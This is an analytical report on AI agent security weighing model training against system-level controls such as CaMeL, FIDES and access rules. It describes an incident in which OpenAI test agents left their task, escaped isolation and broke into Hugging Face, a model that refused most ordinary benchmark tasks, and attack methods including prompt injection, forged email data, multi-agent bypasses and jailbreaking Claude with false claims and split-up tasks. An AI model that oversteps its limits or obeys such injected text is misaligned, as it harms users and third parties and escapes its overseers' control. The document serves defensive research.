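| Supply-chain compromise | 30% | Attackers used a compromised app, plug-in or programming interface |
| Model inversion | 24% | They reconstructed private training data from a model's answers |
| Model evasion | 21% | They crafted an input that a model misjudged |
| Prompt injection | 17% | They got a model to follow hidden instructions |
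| Data poisoning | 15% | They planted material in the data |

IBM describes supply-chain compromise as the most common cause, and it is the largest single category. But inversion, evasion and prompt injection are all attacks on a model's behaviour, and their shares add up to 62%. Because the answers overlap, the share of organisations that experienced at least one of the three could be from 24% to 62%. Which layer ranks first may therefore depend on how finely the survey divides each one. The numbers are also small. If 13% of 600 organisations had AI incidents, that is about 78, and the gap between supply-chain compromise and inversion is about five organisations.

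According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the two most common causes of AI security incidents in 2026 were cloud misconfigurations and compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, at 27% each. Both belong to the system layer. The most expensive incidents, however, were attacks on models. Inversion cost an average of $6.07 million and prompt injection $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. IBM, which sells security software, nonetheless concludes that many AI breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding environment rather than in a particular model.

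### Did missing controls cause the breaches?

The 97% figure, often cited as evidence for the system layer, does not show that missing controls caused the breaches. A missing control causes a breach only if having it would have prevented the breach. Suppose the server that runs the inbox assistant has no login, and a stranger's email gets the assistant to send out the contracts. The company could truthfully report that it lacked proper access controls, but a login would not have stopped the theft, because the assistant was acting for an employee who was allowed to use it.

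The 97% figure also lacks a comparison group. If 97% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked proper controls, the figure would show only that such controls are rare.

In the 2026 edition, 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper controls, while 40% of all 602 organisations surveyed said they used access controls on AI models and data. The rough comparison below assumes that exactly 20% of the 602 had an AI breach.

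| | Used AI access controls | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | about 241 | about 361 |
| With an AI breach | about 10 | about 111 |
| Share with an AI breach | 4% | 31% |

Organisations without access controls would have been more than seven times as likely to suffer an AI breach as those with them. This comparison is better evidence for access controls than the 97% figure alone.

The table probably exaggerates the effect of access controls, though. The two questions may have meant different things, because an organisation could use access controls and decide after a breach that they hadn't been "proper". The table would then count it among those without controls, and the 4% would be too low. Organisations that control access to AI may also be more careful in other ways. The survey can't show how many of the 111 breaches better controls would have prevented.

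### Eleven attacks from one side of the argument

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on AI agents in detail and marks which security principles each one violated. Its summary table and written descriptions differ on three of the attacks, so the totals depend on which of the two is used.

| Principle | What it requires | Violations in the summary table | Violations in the descriptions |
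|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private data doesn't reach untrusted places, and untrusted content doesn't control trusted actions | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | A component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes a check | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Outsiders can't change the parts that enforce security | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to make mistakes | 2 | 1 |

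The coding agent Amp, for example, could edit its own settings file, so malicious text could get it to add commands to the list of those it could run without approval. The paper recommends blocking the agent's access to such files, which would work whatever the model had read.

All eleven attacks worked against real products or tools, but researchers carried them out. Ten come from the blog Embrace The Red, which is one of the authors' listed affiliations, and the eleventh from the security company Zenity. The paper calls the cases representative, though it uses them to illustrate its own thesis. The cases show that established security principles describe these failures well, but not how common each failure is.

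The table also has no column for what the model did, although in all eleven attacks the model acted on instructions from material it was reading. In the attack on the code editor Cursor, simple rewording got past the model's safeguards. The attack also worked only if a developer had switched off approval for the relevant actions, and the agent could read files it didn't need. Better training, a working approval step or narrower file access might each have prevented the theft.

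### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing hub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face knew that an AI system was responsible but did not know which model. OpenAI then said that the agents were its own.

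No outside attacker was directing the agents. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models, and most of the activity came from a research model that only the company's staff used. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, since a test of hacking skills reveals little if the model refuses to try. The agents went beyond their task by communicating through channels they weren't supposed to use, getting onto the internet and entering other organisations' systems. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

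The agents don't seem to have intended harm. OpenAI said the agents were trying to solve the evaluation problem, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This doesn't excuse the model's behaviour, since a safe agent would have stayed within its assigned task.

Protections failed at several organisations.

| Where | What was reduced, missing or inadequate | Layer |
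|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Some safeguards, and the habit of keeping to the task | Model |
| OpenAI's test environment | Full isolation between test runs, and between the tests and the internet | System |
| OpenAI's monitoring | A timely response to earlier warnings | System |
| A customer of the cloud company Modal | A login on a service that could run code | System |
| Hugging Face | Safe handling of uploaded data | System |

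The gap in isolation was in a shared service that supplied software packages to the tests. OpenAI's technical report records that agents had used it to communicate with one another in May and had caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them. The Modal customer's missing login was an ordinary configuration fault of the kind internet scans look for. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Modal's chief technology officer said the agent had used the customer's service but hadn't compromised Modal's own platform.

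Four of the five rows belong to the system layer, but the number of rows doesn't measure that layer's share of the responsibility. The failure in the first row was also necessary, because the other gaps wouldn't have mattered if the agents had kept to their task. The incident doesn't show that safety training fails, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and the outcome might have been different with all of them on. It is a better test of isolation, which had to provide most of the protection and failed.

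*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident shows the need for better implementation, because OpenAI's isolation violated three established principles. The shared service could make outside requests that nobody had authorised, it linked test runs that should have been separate, and it gave agents more access than they needed. Some people take the incident as evidence that no system can contain a sufficiently capable model, but the paper argues that it doesn't prove this.

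This reply is fair as a defence of the guarantee claim, which holds only under certain conditions. But after almost any failure, someone can name a principle that the system violated. If a leading AI company couldn't meet the guarantee's conditions while testing models for dangerous skills, an ordinary company should expect to struggle too. The paper accepts that such systems are hard to build and check, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

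OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. A pause gives staff time to make repairs, but pausing alone doesn't fix a model that strays from its task or a gap in a test environment.

### Two failures in one incident

Suppose strangers send 1,000 malicious emails to companies with inbox assistants. The model follows the hidden instructions 5% of the time, and when it does, the surrounding system lets the contracts out 40% of the time. With these invented numbers, and if the two failures are independent, the number of thefts is

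1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20

If 20 thefts each required both a model failure and a system failure, one investigator could correctly report 20 model failures and another 20 system failures. Halving either failure rate would prevent ten thefts, so a company can't decide which layer to improve first from these counts alone. It would also need to know what each improvement would cost.

An incident list with a single column for "cause" can't show that more than one layer failed. Whoever fills it in may well choose the part that somebody can fix. For instance, the public record of the Claude Code flaw lists the set of approved commands as the cause and omits that the model followed the attacker's instructions.

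Some incidents have a cause in only one layer. The malware in the LiteLLM package stole keys without involving a model, and a user can get a chatbot to give dangerous advice even when its permissions have no faults. But in the attacks on agents described here, and in the Hugging Face incident, a model acted wrongly and the system allowed it to. These cases support the claim that system-layer faults are common in AI security failures, but not the claim that failures usually start there and the model is incidental.

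### What the record leaves out

Successful defences, such as a model ignoring a hidden instruction or a mail server blocking a message the model tried to send, rarely become public. Kumar and colleagues warn that their sources seldom include controls that held, and that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes look worse because they publish more. Failures that companies keep quiet or never notice are also missing.

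Record counts also don't reflect the size of an incident. A malware campaign gets one record in the registry, however many people installed the malware, and so does a flaw that a researcher demonstrated on his own machine.

The most serious gap is the lack of a *denominator*, the number of systems or uses among which the failures occurred. Among the registry's 336 records of generative systems that acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems included real harm, compared with 8% of those involving assistants. These percentages don't measure how dangerous each type of system is, because 92% of the assistant records were disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm, compared with 44% of the records for autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the groups in their full catalogue to have the same mix of sources, the share of records with real harm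 was 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

Comparisons between layers have the same problem. If a database listed 50 thefts through fooled assistants and 500 through exposed servers, exposed servers might be more dangerous, or there might be more of them. Internet scans provide a rough count of exposed servers but don't show how many of them attackers have harmed. For assistants, one would need to know how many are in use, how often they read text from strangers and what they can do with it. The companies that run the assistants have much of this information. They could also add to each incident report what the model did, what the system allowed and which other protections worked.

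## Can system design give guarantees that training cannot?

Software outside the model can prevent a particular action even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, which no training method can yet do. But the guarantee covers only the actions that somebody has thought to forbid, and the software also blocks some actions that users want.

### Forwarding one contract

Suppose the inbox assistant receives a stranger's email with a hidden instruction to forward a supplier's contract to an outside address. The model fails to detect the attack and outputs requests for the surrounding software to find the contract and then send it.

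| Control | Where the theft stops | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | At the search, if she asked only for a summary and the assistant can only read mail | She has to start a new task before the assistant can answer anything |
| Complete mediation | At the sending, because the address isn't on the company's list of contacts | She can't send a contract to a new lawyer until someone adds his address |
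| Information-flow control | At the sending, because untrusted text prompted it and the stranger may not read the contract | She has to approve many legitimate replies too |

Least privilege won't stop the theft if the employee's task needs the same permissions, but it can limit the loss to one supplier's files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't show which actions are authorised.

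Complete mediation requires checking every route by which data can leave, so a check on outgoing mail isn't enough if the assistant can also put the contract's text into a calendar invitation or a web address. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the monitor can consist of several checkpoints, such as network proxies and tool gateways, as long as together they cover every route. If the mail gateway relies on a list of approved addresses, an attacker who is a supplier on that list can still receive a competitor's contract.

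*Information-flow control* closes that gap by attaching labels to data. One label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and another lists the people who may read it. Anything made from several sources is untrusted if any source was, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ann, Ben and Dev may read a price list, the permitted readers of a draft based on both are

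{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ann, Ben, Dev} = {Ann, Ben}

The Microsoft study *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules that use such labels. An agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision or its details, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. The competitor isn't allowed to read the contract, so the agent can't send it to him. But a strict version of the first rule also blocks the employee's genuine reply, because the model had read a stranger's email before it decided to send anything.

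### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Shumailov is an author of both papers. If an employee asked the inbox assistant to answer a supplier's question about late payment, CaMeL would proceed roughly like this:

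1. A planning model sees her request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that fetches the supplier's latest email, finds the relevant clause, drafts a reply and sends it to the supplier's address.
2. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The planning model never sees what the variable contains.
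3. When the program needs to understand the email, the interpreter gives the text to a separate *quarantined* model, which has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a policy and blocks any call that breaks it.

A hidden instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search or send. The email can't change the program, which has no line that forwards the contract to a stranger.

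The quarantined model can still return a bad value. If the program takes the recipient's address from the text of the email, a fraudster could supply his own address without adding any step to the plan, and only the policy check could stop the message. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) uses separate names for these protections. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it takes only actions in the plan made from the user's request. It has *data-flow integrity* if untrusted data can't choose between the plan's branches or set the security-critical details of an action.

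The fixed plan makes the assistant less flexible. The planning model has to write code to handle a search result or an email it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an output description to every tool. If the supplier's email turns out to be about a late delivery, a program written to find a payment clause can't switch to looking up the delivery schedule.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

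*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports the largest of the later tests, covering 15 downloadable models, 13 of them small. It used AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 16.7% to 0.14% (from 2,322 to 20 of 13,935 attempts). When there was no attack, the models completed 59.4% of their tasks without CaMeL and 24.9% with it. CaMeL also more than tripled the number of tokens they processed.

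Small models are a hard test for CaMeL because they often write programs that don't run, and one model did so in 68% of its attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a different benchmark, made up of industrial tasks, with several agents sharing the work and each running CaMeL. They found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. More capable planners thus seem to reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

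The same researchers adapted AgentDojo for several agents and found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. However, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 worked even without CaMeL, so adding it to that model brought no measurable security gain on this benchmark. The researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed, and the argument for CaMeL depends on such attacks.

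A model's own caution can also prevent it from doing useful work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, although these contained no attack. They suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks, so it may not refuse as often in a real office.

Some companies may prefer a weaker defence that completes more tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that, in newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of tasks. A rival defence let 7.5% of attacks succeed but completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack.

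### FIDES and the cost of asking permission

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model decide one step at a time. If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable, but from then on everything it decides counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions.

FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the planner could receive only a "yes" or "no" on whether an email asks for a meeting. A malicious sender could make the answer wrong but couldn't fit a new instruction into one bit, so the policy may let the planner act on the answer.

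Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the restricted answers. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | No defence | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

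The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. The benchmark had scored three successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected them and found that none was a real injection. Hiding text from the planner helped a lot, but only the policy checks stopped the remaining attacks.

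With the four settings weighted equally, task completion fell from 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES. A later Microsoft study, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), reports a smaller loss of "up to 30%" for the original FIDES and CaMeL results. A stronger model, o1, recovered some of the loss, completing 68% of the travel tasks, for example.

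Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES because a careful company would require a person to approve each consequential action by an undefended agent. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed this approval could finish 24.3% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their new agent, PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA gives its planner information about the labels and rules, so the planner can look for a permitted way to do the task before an action is refused.

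PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. People stop reading requests that come too often, so asking less often could make them consider each one more carefully. But a careless endorsement is more dangerous than a careless approval of a single action, because if an attacker has hidden an eleventh item in the list, a user who endorses the email without reading it authorises that item too.

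The number of extra tokens each design needs depends on the task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent in the median task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the adapted CaMeL used 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the adapted FIDES used about 30 times as many.

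### Meta's rule of two

Many companies can't build an interpreter or label all their data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers them a simpler rule, based partly on Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of agent powers. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of three abilities unless a person supervises it. The table applies the rule to the inbox assistant.

| Ability given up | What the assistant does instead | What the company loses |
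|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Access to private data or sensitive systems | Works in a test mailbox with no real files | Answers that depend on its contracts or past emails |
| Changing things or communicating outside | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to everyone else |

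A company can use a list of settings to check whether the rule is met, without following data through a program. But the rule is coarser than FIDES because it applies to a whole session. FIDES can allow untrusted text in the body of a message while requiring that the recipient come from a trusted source. Meta does allow some changes within a session. For example, an agent could research a topic on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

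Meta doesn't claim that the rule is enough by itself. A user may blindly confirm a warning, and an agent that obeys the rule can still give a false answer. A fraudster who has taken over a supplier's account will also look like a "trusted sender".

### The conditions of the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the policy forbids the action, the monitor works correctly and nothing can bypass it. If the policy depends on labels, the labels must also be correct.

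FIDES depends heavily on data being labelled correctly. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a real company doesn't have a list of future attacks. If it forgot to mark the names of attached files as untrusted, a stranger could put an instruction in a file name and the policy would treat it as trusted.

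A company that copies a design doesn't automatically get the design's guarantee. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES, but with its own rules, against attacks that involved outside tools. In three classes of attack, between 11% and 23% of attempts still succeeded. The result shows that adding labels isn't enough, though it doesn't count against the original FIDES.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way to bypass CaMeL when several agents work together. In their example, one agent reads job applications from a database, another coordinates, and another sends messages. Each runs CaMeL correctly. The coordinator summarises the applications and includes the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats the whole instruction as its user's request. An attack hidden in the database can then reach a planning model as trusted text and get it to email the applicants' details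 to a stranger.

CaMeL's original guarantee held for each agent but did not cover the connection between agents. The repair makes agents pass instructions and data separately, with an interpreter to enforce the separation. Against GPT-4.1, the attack success rate was 36.1% with no defence, 0.5% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and zero with the repair.

The designs also differ in what they trust. Kolluri and colleagues explain that CaMeL and FIDES assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A backdoor in the planning model could therefore put the theft into the plan, and a malicious mail connector could copy messages after the policy had approved them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, so its monitor has to stop a forbidden action even if the planner is compromised. For the inbox assistant, the mail gateway should therefore check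 every message without relying on the plan.

Even a correct FIDES policy blocks only direct flows of information. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a greeting to each supplier that a confidential file lists as preferred. The greeting contains no secret, but any supplier that receives one can infer that it is on the list. The timing of messages can also leak information. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because, once the agent had read something secret, it would essentially be forbidden to do anything outsiders can see.

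### Lies that break no rule

A fraudster may not need the assistant to do anything forbidden. Suppose he emails the company from a supplier's hacked account with a new bank account number, and an employee asks the assistant where to send the next payment. CaMeL plans to find the supplier's latest email, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and then show her that number. She pays the fraudster even though every step was permitted and the answer accurately reported the email.

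Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary. FIDES stops the email from choosing who receives the summary, but not from ruining it. A company could require every part of an outgoing message to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant couldn't summarise a stranger's email.

Attackers can also disguise false data as trusted data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an email whose body is laid out to look like the end of one message and the start of another, apparently from a trusted colleague. The mail software handles it as one email, but the model may read it as two. Against leading defences for agents, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, whereas forged data succeeded up to 50%. Labelling the sender and body separately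 should help, because the forged sender would remain part of the untrusted body, but a quarantined model that reads the body could still mistake the forgery for a real message.

False data can also steer a plan that contains a choice. If the assistant has to approve an invoice once the supplier confirms delivery, a fraudster can get it approved by writing that the goods have arrived. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a related attack in which an agent has to pick one item from several and the attacker makes his own look like the right one. An attacker will find it harder to skew an overall judgement of many reviews if the quarantined model reads each review separately, because he then has to control a large share of them.

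Software can catch some of these false statements by comparing them with a record the attacker can't change. Ng and colleagues argue that the software around an agent should accept a task as complete only when it has evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own report. For instance, the inbox assistant could refuse to show new bank details unless they match a supplier record that only two employees can edit. Ng and colleagues found documented checks like this in only two of the 12 agent systems they examined. The approach can verify an account number, but it can't verify that a summary is fair, because there is no record to compare it with.

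### From wishes to rules

An employee might tell the assistant, "Don't share anything sensitive with outsiders." Before a monitor can enforce this, someone has to decide whether a delivery date is sensitive and whether the company's auditor is an outsider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a formal rule correctly translates the instruction only if the two agree in every situation the system could reach. Nobody can check that mechanically, because the instruction is ambiguous.

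Letting a model write the rules has worked badly so far, at least with small models. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, which has the agent's own model write a policy for each request. Attacks succeeded 676 times, on 14 of the 15 models. The policies also blocked legitimate work, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. The larger models in the study were no better at writing policies, though the largest had only 35 billion weights.

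Their own system, CapLite, uses the user's request to limit what the agent can do. Fixed rules identify the details that decide whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. The system acts only if those details appear in the request or the user confirms them. Before reading any outside text, it also fixes the list of actions it can take that would change anything. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. For example, it stops and asks when told to "reply to whoever sent the invoice", because the request doesn't name a recipient. CapLite also doesn't restrict what a message says, so false or private text can still go to a permitted person.

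### Labels that spread and instructions worth following

If a model reads ten documents and writes one sentence, the safe assumption is that all ten influenced it, so the sentence gets the labels of all ten. After a morning of email, nearly everything the assistant writes would be labeled untrusted, and perhaps only one person would be allowed to read it. Researchers call this *label explosion*. CaMeL and FIDES reduce it by hiding text from the planner, but the quarantined model's answers still carry the labels of everything that model read.

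*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each source contributed to an agent's action. For example, the system could remove one email and see whether the agent would still choose the same action. Inspecting the model's internals might provide similar evidence. But these measurements can be wrong, and an attacker could look for text that affects the action but not the measurement, so part of the guarantee would again be statistical.

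Some work also requires following instructions from outside sources. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as its designers intended, because an attacker could have written the file. The right actions depended on what the agent read in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A design that seems practical for office email may therefore be too restrictive for banking.

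A signature from a known supplier or programmer might justify trusting an instruction for a limited purpose but, as with signed packages, it proves where the instruction came from, not that it is safe. The company still has to write a policy for which instructions each sender may give.

### Could a capable model break the enforcement?

Enforcement software has bugs, and a capable model may find them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and got into Hugging Face through a shared service that could reach the internet. People who expect models to become much more capable reasonably doubt that any monitor will keep working against them.

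*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which treats the model as a possible attacker, argues that explicit rules have advantages over a model's behaviour. People can read a rule to find out why it allowed an action, and they can check the enforcing code against a specification. If the code works and the meaning of the rules stays fixed, removing a permission can't allow an action that was previously forbidden. Training offers no such guarantee, and in the research that Zorz reported, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

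These arguments are reasons to build monitors that people can check, but people may not find every bug before a model does. Operating systems still need security patches after decades of work to find their bugs. A proof can rule out some kinds of bug, but only in the code it covers and only if its assumptions hold.

Enforcement is also harder to break when it relies on less code. A gateway that compares an address with a list can be a small program, whereas a service that fetches software packages from the internet is much harder to check. If the inbox assistant can reach the outside world only through that gateway, a capable model has much less code to search for mistakes.

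## What can only the model layer do?

A gateway that checks addresses can't stop harm contained in the assistant's answer. Suppose an employee asks the inbox assistant for a convincing fake notice from the company's bank and copies the text off the screen. He is allowed to use the assistant, and it opens no file and sends no message, so permission checks don't block him. Stopping him requires judging his request or the assistant's answer, which is what safety training and learned filters are for.

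Some systems avoid the problem by limiting their output. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay that treats safety as a property of the system, gives the example of a program that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The program can't give anyone instructions for a weapon, however clever its model is. An office assistant can't be limited in this way, because people want it to write things that nobody could list in advance.

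### When the customer is the attacker

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign run with Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing code to exploit flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

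The group had accounts with Anthropic and ran Claude Code inside its own software, so it controlled much of the system layer, including the tools Claude could use. Least privilege protects a deployer from a misled agent, but here the deployer was the attacker and wanted the agent to have broad access. The remaining obstacles were the victims' defences, Claude's training and Anthropic's checks on its customers.

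Claude's training did hinder the operators, who had to persuade it to take part by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate alone. This worked until the sustained activity across many requests triggered detection. Anthropic then ended the attack by banning the accounts, a system-layer control, as it identified them over the next ten days. Better judgement by the model could have stopped the attack before the first break-in.

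Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same weakness in later cases. An Iranian user built spyware and fake login pages with Claude's help. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. Claude also helped a cell in northern Yemen with guidance software for rockets and missiles, although the safeguards blocked many of its requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

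Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But they are newer, so attackers have had less time to try them.

All this evidence comes from a developer describing its own customers. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such records include only the misuse the company detected. They also leave out people who gave up after a refusal, so we can't tell from them how much harm safety training prevents.

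### Stricter limits on dangerous skills

Anthropic built its filters for questions about biological and other weapons to stop users of this kind, and has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. In June 2025 OpenAI set out an approach for biology that combined stronger safeguards, wider testing, help from outside experts and tighter security. In August 2026 it said it was applying the same approach to cyberattacks.

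OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. It also put classifiers around the model and searches for misuse afterwards. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one request in twelve for the other protections to catch.

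OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most dangerous skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get them at first. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version does defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but won't create exploits. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. The company warns that these safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity.

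### A phishing email and a weapon

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually can't judge such requests. They wrote that the harm in an answer depends on who uses it and how, which is information the model doesn't have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing. The sender of a phishing email writes that a project deadline is close and asks the reader to open a link. Honest people send emails like this every day. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences elsewhere, for example in mail scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think it is easier to judge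 an account than a single request, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries and sometimes at the attack that followed. The 2025 spying campaign supports this view.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepted several of their points but rejected their blanket conclusion. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought.

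A simple calculation helps to test both positions. Suppose a share p of the people who make a certain request mean harm. Refusing one of them prevents harm worth H, and refusing an honest user loses a benefit worth B. A model that can't tell these people apart should refuse them all if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Request | p | H | B | Harm prevented per request | Benefit lost per request | Better policy |
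|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polite email with a link | 0.1% | $100 | $1 | $0.10 | about $1 | Write it |
| Complete instructions for a nerve agent | 0.1% | $100 million | $1,000 | $100,000 | about $1,000 | Refuse |

The model has equally little information about the user in both rows, but it should refuse the second request because a single misuse could be catastrophic and very few honest people need complete instructions. H is low for the email because a fraudster can write one himself and a mail scanner may still catch it. This supports O'Keefe, because a model can sometimes make a good decision without the missing context.

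Narayanan and Kapoor, whose own weapons example is a pathogen, would dispute the value of H. They say that information about pathogens is already online and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. If so, a refusal prevents less harm than it seems to. Most of the questions an attacker would need to ask would also concern ordinary biology, such as how to keep cells alive, and refusing those would greatly hinder honest researchers. Refusals therefore work much better against someone who asks for the full instructions at once than against someone who asks for them in harmless-looking pieces.

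The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They also call a blanket refusal to generate nude images a worthwhile tradeoff, even though the model can't determine whether the person shown consented. They wanted red teams to give early warning of AI that could automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish, and the campaign Anthropic detected 18 months later came close to that. As models do more of an attacker's work, their refusals prevent more harm.

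Another response is to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should get answers that could be used for good or harm. Verification would have tested the spies' claim to work for security firms, which Claude had no way to check. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra follow a similar idea. But the system must first recognise which answers to restrict. With free text, that usually takes a learned classifier, so such access control depends on the model layer.

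### Judgement within the rules

No policy can list every harmful act, so the model has to use judgement about actions that the rules allow. An employee who tells the inbox assistant to delete old drafts may have forgotten that one of them is an unfinished contract. The assistant has permission to delete it, but a good assistant would ask first.

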